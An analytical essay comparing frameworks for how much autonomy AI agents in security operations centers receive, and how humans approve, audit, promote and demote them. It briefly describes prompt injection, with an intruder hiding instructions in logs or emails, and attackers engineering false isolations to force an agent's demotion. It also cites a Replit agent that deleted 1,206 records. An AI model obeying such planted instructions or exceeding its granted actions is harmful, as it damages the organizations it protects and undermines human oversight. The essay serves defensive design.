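### The three equations

The framework rests on these equations:

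- *A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)
- *H* = 1 − *A*
- *T* = α₁*E* + α₂*P* + α₃(1 − *U*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Autonomy, from 0 (manual) to 1 (fully autonomous) |
| *C*, *R* | The task's complexity and risk, each from 0 to 1 |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Weights for complexity and risk, each from 0 to 1 |
| *H* | Human involvement, from 0 to 1 |
| *T* | Trust, the analyst's confidence in the AI, from 0 to 1 |
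| *E*, *P*, *U* | How well the AI explains itself, its past performance and its uncertainty |
| α₁, α₂, α₃ | Weights for those three, which must add up to 1 |

The first equation starts at full autonomy and subtracts a penalty. A complex or risky task makes the penalty larger, and trust makes it smaller. The result corresponds to a level:

| Level | Published *A* | Implied *H* | Example from the framework |
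|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | About 0 | About 1 | Analysts read raw logs and isolate computers by hand |
| 1, AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | Software scores alerts and recommends actions |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 | Software starts an isolation workflow but waits for approval before isolating critical servers |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | 0.2–0.3 | Agents isolate compromised computers; analysts step in when the AI is unsure |
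| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | 0–0.1 | Agents contain ransomware and begin recovery; analysts audit |

Suppose both λ weights are 0.5, and a SOC scores isolating the 3 a.m. workstation at *C* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8, with *T* = 0.6. The penalty is (0.25 + 0.40) × 0.4 = 0.26, so *A* is 0.74. That is Level 3, so the software isolates the workstation without asking for approval. For blocking a known malicious address, the scores might be *C* = 0.1, *R* = 0.2 and *T* = 0.9. The penalty is 0.015, so *A* is about 0.99, which is Level 4.

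Mohsin and colleagues don't set the λ weights or explain how to measure complexity and risk, so a SOC has to choose these numbers itself. The weights strongly affect the result. With both at 1 instead of 0.5, the same workstation gets *A* = 0.48, which is Level 2.

The trust score can also be the same for very different assistants. Suppose the three weights are equal and two assistants both have *U* = 0.4. One explains itself well but has a poor record (*E* = 0.9, *P* = 0.3), while the other explains itself badly but is usually right (*E* = 0.3, *P* = 0.9). Both get *T* = 0.6, so the formula allows them the same autonomy over the workstation, although most SOC managers would want the second one deciding what to isolate at night.

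### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

If *T* is 1, the penalty is zero and *A* is 1 for any task, including isolating every server in the company. When the λ weights add up to 1, as in the worked examples, the penalty can't exceed 1 − *T*, so *A* is at least *T*. An assistant with a trust score of 0.9 therefore reaches Level 4 on every task, however dangerous. Mohsin and colleagues write that critical decisions such as company-wide containment should stay under human oversight, but the equation doesn't enforce this.

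The formula also assigns too much autonomy to untrusted software on easy tasks. When trust is zero and the weights are 0.5, a task with *C* = *R* = 0.1 gets *A* = 0.9, which is Level 4 autonomy.

*A* can also be negative, because the λ weights don't have to add up to 1. With both weights at 1, a task with *C* = 0.8, *R* = 0.9 and *T* = 0.2 gives *A* = −0.36 and *H* = 1.36, although both are supposed to stay between 0 and 1. Requiring the λ weights to add up to no more than 1, as the trust weights do, would fix this.

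The published ranges leave gaps too. Isolating a payment server might score *C* = 0.75 and *R* = 1, which at *T* = 0.6 and equal weights gives *A* = 0.65. This is too high for Level 2 and too low for Level 3, so the manager can't tell whether the software should wait for approval. A value of exactly 0.4 belongs to both Level 1 and Level 2. The ranges are approximate. A SOC could close the gaps by setting its own cutoffs, but then two SOCs using the same formula could give the same server different levels.

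### The autonomy software has and the autonomy it should have

Mohsin and colleagues define autonomy as a system's ability to carry out tasks and make decisions without continuous human intervention. Their equation doesn't measure that ability, because a riskier task lowers the score without making the agent any less independent. If an administrator lets an agent isolate any server without approval, it can do so even when the equation gives an autonomy score of 0.2.

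*A* makes more sense as a recommendation. A manager can then compare the recommended level with what the product actually does and look into any difference. But *H* also becomes a recommendation, so it doesn't show whether anyone is actually watching the software.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, written at ExxonMobil, that gives an agent one level for what it can technically do and another for what the organization allows. The allowed level can't exceed the capability level. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower allowed level if it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, where a person starts each task, the developers have to redesign the application.

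This procedure handles the fully trusted agent better than the equation does, because a good record can't cancel out an unacceptable risk. It also takes reversibility into account. At the third of the five allowed levels, an action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. An agent at this level could isolate an ordinary workstation unattended, provided analysts can reconnect it. The procedure is less precise than the equation because reviewers have to judge what risk is acceptable, but the equation's precision depends on scores that someone also has to judge.

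### The simulated port

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an AI assistant they used in a cyber range, a simulated network where defenders can practice. The range reproduced a shipping port on 55 virtual machines. In each exercise, a blue team of ten defended the port against a red team of four. The attackers tried to falsify readings from water-depth sensors, take over a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt an autonomous train.

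In *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a SIEM posts alerts to the team's Slack channel, and the assistant discards duplicates. A classifier then sorts the rest into benign and suspicious by comparing each alert with the 15 most similar past alerts. For a suspicious alert, the assistant looks up related records in two knowledge graphs, which map how computers, incidents and other items connect. One graph covers past exercises, and the other covers the current exercise. The language model GPT-4o uses these records to write a summary, recommend actions and explain its reasoning. A person then decides whether to open a ticket.

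The classifier did well on the exercise data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it catches, rose from 0.953 to 0.999 as the researchers added copies of malicious alerts. The higher score may be inflated, because copies of the same alert could end up in both the training data and the test data. The classifier would then be tested on alerts it was trained on, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they prevented this.

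Mohsin and colleagues report much broader improvements:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Investigation time | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

These are large gains, but the paper doesn't report how the researchers obtained the earlier figures or whether the teams faced comparable attacks. The blue team may also have improved with practice.

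The exercises didn't test the equations. Mohsin and colleagues report no values for complexity, risk or trust, and don't compare a calculated *A* with the autonomy CyberAlly had. They describe in words how it moved from Level 1 to Level 2, and then to a conditional Level 3 for low-risk tasks, as analysts came to trust it. A proper test would calculate *A* for each type of action in advance, run some exercises at that level and others a level higher or lower, and compare the damage from attacks with the damage from mistakes.

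The calculation would have been worth doing in the train scenario, where CyberAlly isolated programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machinery, before it suggested a wider inspection. Cutting off a train's controllers is not a low-risk task. The paper places this among the actions that analysts supervised without approving each one, but doesn't explain what risk score would justify that.

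*DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group, returns to advising human defenders. It presents an assistant for them and evaluates it on data from cyber-range exercises. The paper focuses on whether the assistant's answers are faithful to the evidence and to the order of events, which would help an analyst judge a recommendation but doesn't establish when software should act alone.

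### Whether human control has to fall as autonomy rises

The second equation adds no information, since *H* can be calculated from *A*. Mohsin and colleagues also use *H* for two different ideas, first human involvement and later the degree of human control. Involvement is how much of the work people do, so it falls almost by definition when software takes over. Control is how much people can change what the software does, which doesn't have to fall by the same amount.

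In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can provide a lot of both. He blames the ten-step scale and the driving levels for spreading the belief that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still frames the picture and can tap a different focus point.

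A more serious example is a pump that gives pain medication after surgery. A simple drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that chooses every dose from sensor readings is more automated but gives the patient no more control. Shneiderman prefers a third design, in which the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for medication, software chooses a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control center.

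Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, which can contain a device without approval, is a similar case in a SOC. Microsoft says it leaves the security team "in complete control of investigating, remediating, and bringing assets back online". According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, the team can also exempt particular users, devices and addresses in advance. A product that isolates computers just as quickly but has no exemptions and no release button would have the same *H* if the tasks and trust scores were the same.

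The best reply is that people lose control over the decision itself, because they can only reverse an isolation afterward, as at step 7 of the ten-step scale. Shneiderman accepts that some tasks, such as deploying an airbag, leave no time for human control, and that people find it hard to stay alert and keep up their skills when they rarely act. Shneiderman also calls for objective measures of control, so "high control" is for now partly a matter of opinion. Zheng and colleagues agree with Mohsin and colleagues on the general direction, writing that control becomes less direct as allowed autonomy increases.

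*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, answers part of this objection by moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person controls urgent actions, such as quarantining a computer that is sending out data, by setting operating limits in advance rather than approving each action. But under the framework, people don't count as oversight if they lack the skill, information or time to judge an action, so an exemption list that nobody has reviewed for a year gives a SOC very little control.

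Shneiderman has the better case for ordinary workstations, because analysts can exempt them from isolation beforehand and release them afterward. In the port exercises, analysts reversed some of CyberAlly's unintended blocks, a form of control that *H* doesn't record. The inverse relationship is more accurate for actions that nobody can undo. It also becomes more accurate as the number of actions grows, since an analyst who can check three isolations in an hour can't check 300. A SOC would learn more by recording separately what its staff can do before, during and after each type of action.

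### Other research taxonomies

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) distinguishes automation from autonomy differently. Automated software carries out predefined tasks, while autonomous software adapts to situations its designers didn't program for. By this definition, even a playbook that isolates workstations unattended is only automated.

Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, sets out six levels, numbered 0 to 5, for tools that mainly carry out penetration testing, or authorized attacks that look for weaknesses. The levels depend on which of four jobs the AI can do:

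- At Level 2, it helps plan an attack, and a person carries it out.
- At Level 3, it also scans for weaknesses and exploits them, but needs a person for unusual cases and for mitigation.
- At Level 4, it covers mitigation too, with some human oversight.
- At Level 5, it does all four jobs in all conditions without human intervention.

The same four jobs appear at Levels 4 and 5, so the levels differ only in the person's role. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system is not Level 5 if a person can veto the AI at any point, and that even reviewing its work later keeps a human in the loop. By that standard, Level 4 in Mohsin and colleagues' framework would not be fully autonomous, because analysts periodically audit the AI.

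The main example is XBOW, a penetration-testing system that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing "no human input", but the company's security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. In June 2025 Mayoral-Vilches placed XBOW at Levels 3–4, along with CAI, a tool from Mayoral-Vilches's own company. More capable software wouldn't have moved XBOW to Level 5 while people still reviewed its findings. The concern is that buyers who take "autonomous" literally will reduce their own oversight of a product whose maker relies on human checks.

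Two literature surveys grade systems by authority. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses four levels, from software that only recommends to software that works alone from end to end, and assigns them by the authority each system's designers intended. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), which covers AI for running IT services, uses five levels and assigns them by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. The second approach suits a SOC manager better because customers can change a product's permissions after it is designed.

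Take an agent that investigates every alert by itself but waits for approval before isolating anything:

| Taxonomy | What sets the level | Where the agent belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | Complexity, risk and trust in the equation; who acts in the descriptions | Level 2 of 0–4 by description |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the organization allows, with capability rated separately | Allowed level 3 of 1–5 |
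| Mayoral-Vilches | Which jobs the AI does, and whether a person can intervene | Level 3 of 0–5 at most |
| *A Survey on Agentic Security* | The authority its designers intended | Level 2 of 0–3 |
| *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* | The strongest action without a new human decision | Rated on its investigation, because isolation needs a new decision |

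## Frameworks that set a separate level for each kind of action

An agent that investigates alerts alone but waits for approval before isolating a computer has two levels of autonomy, and a single number leaves one of them out. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (August 2026) records both. Zeltser, who created a version of Linux for analyzing malicious software, argues in a summary for SANS that leaders should decide on autonomy one kind of action at a time, because an agent's actions differ in how much harm a mistake could do. Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed separate levels in 2000, but for four stages of handling information, whereas Zeltser's classes are kinds of action that an organization can permit or forbid.

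The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow, such as removing phishing messages or isolating computers, in which a mistake by the AI would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions:

- how independently the AI may take each kind of action
- who answers for what it does
- the gate, where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action
- the residual risk, meaning the harm that could still happen, and the safeguard that limits it
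- the events that reopen the decision, and the date when the row expires

Many SOCs have no such record. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and another 39% used it informally with no policy. In the second group, a manager who wants to know what an agent may do at night has to check the product settings and ask whoever chose them.

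### Five levels and five kinds of action

Zeltser adapts five levels from the driving standard. At L0 (Manual), people do everything. At L1 (Advisory), the AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts. At L2 (Supervised), the AI acts after a person approves. This is Gartner's Level 3. At L3 (Conditional), the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions. At L4 (Independent), the AI acts alone, and a person audits the results. Zeltser sees the biggest jump in authority between L2 and L3, where the AI first acts without a person approving each action.

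The AI can have a different level for each of five classes of action:

| Class | What it covers | What a mistake costs | Example at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Querying data | Changes nothing, but may expose sensitive data | Searching the logs |
| Write | Changing something the AI can change back | Recoverable at a price, once someone notices | Isolating the workstation |
| Send | Contacting anyone outside the team that runs the agent | Nobody can unsend a message | Emailing the accounts employee |
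| Spend | Committing money, credits or quota | The budget may be gone before anyone looks | Renting cloud capacity to analyze a disk |
| Delete | Destroying something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can restore | May be permanent | Killing the suspicious program |

If one command falls into two classes, the lower level applies to the whole command. Suppose a SOC lets its agent isolate workstations on its own (Write L3) but requires approval for messages to other departments (Send L2). If a single command isolates a workstation and emails its user, the isolation has to wait until someone approves the email. The SOC can avoid this delay by splitting the command in two, so that the agent isolates the workstation at once and only the email waits.

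Zeltser classifies playbooks and scripts by their effects. If nobody can predict what a piece of code will do, every class of action it might perform stays at L2, and a person inspects the code before each run. This rule suits an AI agent that writes its own scripts during an investigation, though the inspections take away much of its speed.

### The test that separates write from delete

To tell a Write from a Delete, the SOC lists everything the action changes in the target system, such as the endpoint product or the mail server. The action is a Write if the AI could reverse every change from within that system, using only the authority it already has and no saved copy. Otherwise, it is a Delete.

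**Isolating a host** is a Write action. It cuts the computer off from the network and changes nothing else, and the AI can reconnect it from the same endpoint product.

**Quarantining a file** is a Delete. The AI removes the file from its folder, and it can be restored only from the quarantined copy, which the endpoint product erases after a set number of days.

**Killing a process**, or stopping a running program, is also a Delete, whether the program is a stuck web server or an intruder's tool. The computer can restart the program, but the program's data in memory is lost.

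Zeltser classes quarantine as a Delete, even though people can recover quarantined files, because a safeguard can fail. If recoverable actions counted as Writes, a team could reclassify any dangerous action by adding a backup, and the classification would be wrong if the backup failed. The safeguard belongs in the residual-risk column, and it can still justify a higher autonomy level within the Delete class. For example, Zeltser would let an agent handle routine removals alone if it moves phishing messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of erasing them.

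Under Zeltser's rule, isolating a device behind a full VPN tunnel, one of the problem cases on Microsoft's list, is a Delete because the agent can't reconnect it. A SOC that puts "isolates hosts" under Write should first find out which of its computers can't receive the reconnect command and exclude them from that permission.

### Why a reversible action can still need approval

An action's class is a poor guide to how much damage it could do to the business, because the test covers only changes inside the system where the AI acts. Isolating a payment server is a Write, like isolating a spare laptop, even though reconnecting the server restores only its network connection and not the sales missed while it was offline. Quarantining one harmless file is a Delete, although few people would notice.

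Zeltser deals with that damage through the gate. To decide whether an action needs a person's approval, the SOC weighs its blast radius (how much harm a mistake could cause) against whether someone could undo the action before the harm spreads. An agent could be allowed to isolate workstations without approval but need a person's approval to isolate any server, even though both actions are Writes. The same class can also have different levels in different workflows. Killing processes might have a high level in a workflow that restarts stuck services but a low level in one that stops suspicious programs, because killing a program erases its memory, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did.

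Response teams were weighing similar downsides before AI agents existed. IACD's *Low Regret Automated Response* (2018), from a US project on automating cyber defense, recommended comparing the benefit of each automated action with the regret if it turned out to be wrong. It also pointed out that many organizations insisted on reviewing their own response actions, yet let antivirus vendors take the same actions without being able to see how the software chose them. A SOC could repeat this inconsistency in the matrix by keeping its agent's file quarantines at L2 while its antivirus software quarantines files without approval.

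### The endpoint-isolation row from start to finish

One of Zeltser's sample rows covers endpoint isolation. The values are invented, but they are specific enough to follow through a year.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Endpoint isolation, started by a detection |
| Autonomy | Read L4; Write L2 |
| Accountable person | SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident response lead approves any server, or more than five workstations |
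| Residual risk and safeguard | The AI could isolate a machine the business depends on; every isolation pages the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a machine within minutes |
| Reevaluation | Two false isolations in a quarter keep Write at L2 or return it there; an accurate quarter is grounds for L3 within limits |
| Expiration | The default date for the whole matrix |

At first, an agent can search the logs by itself when an alert fires at 3 a.m., but it has to ask an analyst before isolating a workstation. If nobody answers, the workstation stays connected.

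After a quarter of accurate isolations, the SOC manager may raise Write to L3. The agent can then isolate the workstation immediately if the detection is high-confidence and the incident involves no more than five workstations. The on-call lead gets a page and can have a wrong isolation reversed. Isolating a server or a sixth workstation still requires the incident response lead's approval. Only the accountable person may grant the agent more autonomy, however good its record.

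#### How much an accurate quarter proves

A SOC that counts only the isolations that took place can overestimate an agent's accuracy when deciding whether to promote it, because analysts at L2 reject the mistaken requests they spot. An agent could ask to isolate 30 computers in a quarter, be wrong about ten, and still have no false isolations on record if analysts caught all ten. Zeltser recommends logging what people blocked as well as what they approved. The manager should base the promotion on both, since nobody will be there to reject the bad requests at L3.

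The number of isolations matters too, because an agent that gets one in ten wrong still has about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The threshold for demotion doesn't account for the number of isolations either. Two false isolations return an agent to L2 whether they occur out of 20 (a 10% error rate) or out of 400 (0.5%). A SOC could fix this by requiring a minimum number of cases and setting an error rate instead of a count.

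Zeltser also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, such as an email or a web page. Zeltser advises keeping actions with serious consequences at L2, or tightening their limits, when an agent reads such material. Logs can also carry hidden instructions, because an intruder chooses the names of the files and commands that appear in them. The cap of five workstations therefore limits the damage if an agent is deceived or makes a mistake.

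#### Demotion

If the promoted agent wrongly isolates two computers in a quarter, the accountable person has grounds to return Write to L2. The second mistake reopens the decision, but the agent keeps its permissions until someone reconfigures the software. If that mistake happens on a Friday night, the agent may keep isolating computers all weekend. Zeltser suggests measuring how long a SOC takes to reopen a grant after such a mistake, and then how long it takes to reconfigure the software.

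The blogger shyanming proposes a faster rule in *Earned, Not Configured*, under which an incident immediately lowers the agent's level for that class of action and a person reviews the change afterward. Promotion stays slow and needs a person's approval. Automatic demotion is safer when the agent is malfunctioning, but an intruder could use it to stop the agent from isolating computers without permission. The intruder could provoke two false isolations, perhaps by making harmless computers look infected, and attack after the agent is demoted. A SOC that adopts automatic demotion should send an urgent page when it happens and have a person ready to approve isolations.

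#### Expiry

When the row expires, every grant above L2 falls to L2 until the accountable person renews the row. Grants at L2 or below don't change. The agent can no longer isolate a workstation on its own. The rule also covers Read, so each log search needs approval, which slows even an agent that never earned its promotion.

Suppose the row expired at midnight and nobody renewed it. If the 3 a.m. investigation takes 30 searches and an analyst needs 20 seconds to approve each one, the approvals add ten minutes. If no analyst is awake, the investigation doesn't start. Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment* reports that in 2025 the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. It calls a ten-minute delay in that window "a catastrophic surrender of control". The wording is strong and the company sells automated containment, but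 ten minutes is about a seventh of the 72.

Zeltser intends the inconvenience to push the accountable person to renew the row, revise it or retire the agent. The Salesloft Drift breach shows why some expiry is useful. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Authorization* describes how attackers used access tokens that had stayed active months after the business reason for them had ended. A SOC can keep the benefit and avoid most of the risk by setting the expiry for a weekday morning, warning the accountable person weeks ahead and naming a deputy who can renew.

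A grant's expiry date is separate from the lifetime of the agent's credentials, the keys or tokens that let it use other systems. Zeltser suggests matching the default expiry to a cycle the organization already has, such as an annual policy review. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that an agent's credential should last only as long as its task, often minutes. The two are compatible, since an agent could hold a year-long grant to isolate workstations but receive a new credential for each incident, so that a stolen credential would soon be useless.

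### The Standing Authority Matrix

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is a simpler way to authorize fast responses. As Zeltser describes it, the table covers machine-speed actions that are "small and reversible by design". Each entry names an approver and explains how to roll the action back. Listed actions run without further approval, while all others require a human to approve them. Zeltser says he and Fuller arrived at the idea independently.

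A list like this is quick to use during an attack, because an analyst only needs to check whether the action is on it. Its entry requirement also accounts for size and reversibility, whereas Zeltser's matrix treats a large but reversible action like any other Write until someone sets the gate. However, the list has no intermediate levels, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that recommends an isolation from one that prepares the isolation and waits for a click. As Zeltser describes it, the list also covers only fast response actions, while his matrix includes slower work, such as cleaning up old firewall rules or answering customers' security questionnaires.

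### The Agentic Trust Framework

Josh Woodruff's Agentic Trust Framework assigns one level, from Intern to Principal, to the whole agent. It applies Zero Trust, a security approach that trusts no user or system by default, and starts with five questions about each agent: who it is, what it is doing, what data it takes in and gives out, where it can go, and what happens if it goes rogue. Controls for the last question include a switch that lets a person stop the agent in under a second and, where possible, a way to undo what it did.

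Woodruff's framework still requires organizations to list the actions and resources each agent may use, and to cap how often it acts and how much any one action can affect. But for every action on its list, a Senior agent acts first and notifies someone afterward. If a SOC wants an agent to isolate workstations on its own but ask before deleting email, it has to take email deletion off the Senior agent's list and give it to a Junior agent.

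| Action | Security Autonomy Matrix, after the promotion | Standing Authority Matrix | Agentic Trust Framework, Senior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one workstation | AI acts alone on a high-confidence detection | Runs alone if listed | AI acts and notifies, if permitted |
| Isolate a payment server | Incident response lead approves | Reversible but not small, so a person approves | AI acts and notifies, if permitted |
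| Kill a suspicious program | Delete, which Zeltser would keep at a low level | Small but not reversible, so a person approves | AI acts and notifies, if permitted |

Promotion is more demanding in Woodruff's framework. To become a Principal, an agent needs more than 99% accuracy and has to pass adversarial testing, in which people try to make it fail. Zeltser leaves such conditions to whoever writes the row. Woodruff sets minimum periods for the accuracy thresholds but no minimum number of actions. If an agent took only 50 actions in its eight weeks as a Senior, one mistake would leave it at 98% and block its promotion, while a perfect score would be weak evidence that it was right 99% of the time.

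Demotion is also narrower in Zeltser's matrix. If an agent sends a misleading reply to an outside researcher, the accountable person can lower the agent's Send grant and leave its other grants unchanged. In Woodruff's framework, a significant incident demotes a Principal agent as a whole. That makes sense if the incident suggests that someone has tampered with the agent, but it is excessive if the agent is just bad at one job.

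### Enforcing the levels

A row has little effect unless software enforces it, and Zeltser acknowledges that few of the products agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. Email permissions come closest. Microsoft Outlook separates permission to send from permission to read and write, and Gmail offers a send-only permission, although its broader permissions combine sending with reading. If neither software nor a manual check can enforce a level, Zeltser advises granting a lower one that the SOC can enforce.

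The product may also have automation that the row doesn't cover, such as Microsoft's attack disruption, which doesn't wait for approval. Even if an analyst approves every isolation by the agent, as the row specifies, attack disruption could still isolate the workstation without approval. Zeltser recommends regularly comparing a sample of rows with the actual settings, but a reviewer would find this discrepancy only by looking beyond the agent's own permissions.

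Another difficulty arises when the same agent works in several workflows. If it uses one account with all the permissions it needs across them, the most permissive row in effect governs all its work. Zeltser's solution is to give the agent a separate identity for each workflow and not let it choose which one it uses. Separate identities don't prevent an agent from gaining authority by asking another agent to act for it, so the SOC must also control what agents can ask of one another.

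AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a "graduated autonomy" pattern for building some of this. A database stores each agent's current trust state, and the agent gains permissions by staying reliable and loses them when its performance drops. This could shorten the delay between a demotion and the change in settings. A SOC that followed Zeltser would still have a person approve each increase in autonomy.

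Woodruff (2026), in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, quotes Cisco's Jeetu Patel telling a security conference to "authorize every single action". Software can do this by checking each command against the matrix, but people can't keep approving every action for long. The Cloud Security Alliance cites an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted 1,206 records in seconds, and argues that at 5,000 operations a minute, asking for consent each time only causes fatigue. A Delete grant at L2 therefore needs a limit on how many requests the agent can make, or a way for analysts to judge them in batches.

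### The cost of keeping the table current

Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows, which takes little work. A larger SOC might have 25 workflows. With five classes in each, it could have up to 125 grants, and if the rows expire every six months, someone has to review an agent's record 50 times a year. The SOC may also need 25 identities for one agent. A busy manager could easily start renewing rows without checking the evidence, so Zeltser proposes tracking how often that happens.

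Universities have faced a similar problem with human staff. EDUCAUSE's *Information Security Approval Matrix* (2023), a conference session, lists 18 actions that people request from security offices, from viewing and exporting to blocking and redacting. The approver for each depends on the type and sensitivity of the data, and could be a department, the data's owner or human resources. Zeltser's five classes are a much shorter list, but a SOC still has to work out who can approve an action on a system that another department owns.

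The work is easiest to justify for actions that an agent takes often and that could do real harm, such as isolation. A row for an agent that only reads one ticket queue would probably take more work than it was worth, and Zeltser's entry rule excludes most such agents.

### Reported use and criticism

No organization appears to have published results from using the Security Autonomy Matrix, and no independent critique of it seems to exist. Eight security practitioners, three of them from SANS, gave Zeltser comments on the guide. Their comments may have improved the guide, but they are not evidence that SOCs using the matrix wrongly isolate fewer systems or respond faster. Fuller's matrix has no published results either.

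The Agentic Trust Framework has one reported case, from Woodruff's own account. After a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges, an unnamed healthcare IT team gave an agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for four weeks. People approved more than 95% of its proposals without changes. The account ends while the agent is still a Junior, so it doesn't show how the agent behaved when nobody checked its actions first.

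Attribit ID, which promotes a rival approach, calls Woodruff's framework the most operationally complete specification of its kind but objects that it relies on verifying agents. Attribit ID argues that organizations should instead build environments that restrict what an agent can do before anyone verifies it. The objection is only partly fair, because Woodruff also requires limits on an agent's actions and resources. It does apply to promotion in both frameworks, where agents with a good record gain wider authority. An agent that has correctly isolated 200 workstations can still be deceived on the next one, and a limit of five workstations per incident would limit the damage regardless of the agent's record.

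## Evidence on how well levels predict human supervision

Most autonomy scales are based on a prediction that as automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but operators notice less and recover worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In a SOC, an agent that isolates computers on its own would save analysts the most work during routine operation but leave them least prepared when it mistakes an intruder for a technician.

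### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant a higher level within one of the four functions (from acquiring information to implementing an action), automation of a later function, or both.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

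| Measure | Average tau as automation rises |
|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails and people take over | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing) | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, though the workload result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, not by how much, so a SOC can't use −0.34 to estimate how many more intrusions its analysts would miss.

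The trade-off between routine performance and recovery was sharpest when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of them measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for drawing the line there. In the 3 a.m. workstation example, the change happens when the agent goes from describing the evidence to recommending isolation. On Gartner's scale, that is the step from Level 1 to Level 2, well before the agent is allowed to act.

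In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the 18 experiments, 30 people benefited most when software carried out actions for them, but this was also when they recovered worst from failures. Their situation awareness, however, was higher when software made the decisions.

### Professionals in complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. In one of the four, military personnel did work outside their expertise. More automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots, worsened that of the military personnel, and made no significant difference in the other two experiments. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery from a failure, and it found no effect from more automation. The shortage of professionals is a serious gap in the evidence, but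 one experiment is too little to show that professionals recover just as well with more automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator. The crews followed procedures with varying amounts of help from software. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

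Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the software that guided the operators kept working. They also objected that the study had only eight crews per condition and no measure of routine performance. Their other objection was that operators in the awareness test identified which readings mattered rather than reporting what the readings were. The operators' ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop did fit the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in a response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

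The objection about the valve matters most for a SOC. An intruder who reaches a server while the agent is working properly resembles the stuck valve, and more automation may well help analysts deal with that. But the nuclear experiment didn't include a failure of the guidance software, which is the closer comparison for an agent that wrongly judges the intruder harmless.

Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis included no real operators and that its relevance to complex work is uncertain. Students may be adequate substitutes for operators for some purposes. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a US nuclear research program, concludes that students can help identify workload problems, but this doesn't establish that they would notice the same automation errors as experts.

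*Teaming with Technology*, a newer meta-analysis by Johnson, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and software as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results don't settle the dispute either, because an agent that adapts in this way has no fixed level to compare with another.

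Experience in industry raises doubts about ranking automation at all. Besides the airlines that gave up rigid levels, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a case from oil drilling. A software architect asked a 2014 industry workshop whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence because they had trained pilots on the levels and used them in daily operations, but neither case included a measurement of how well people supervised the automation.

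SOCs have the same ranking problem. If one agent only investigates and one playbook only isolates, neither is more automated overall. None of the 18 experiments compared systems like these, and the researchers had no way to rank such systems.

### How often people accept a wrong verdict

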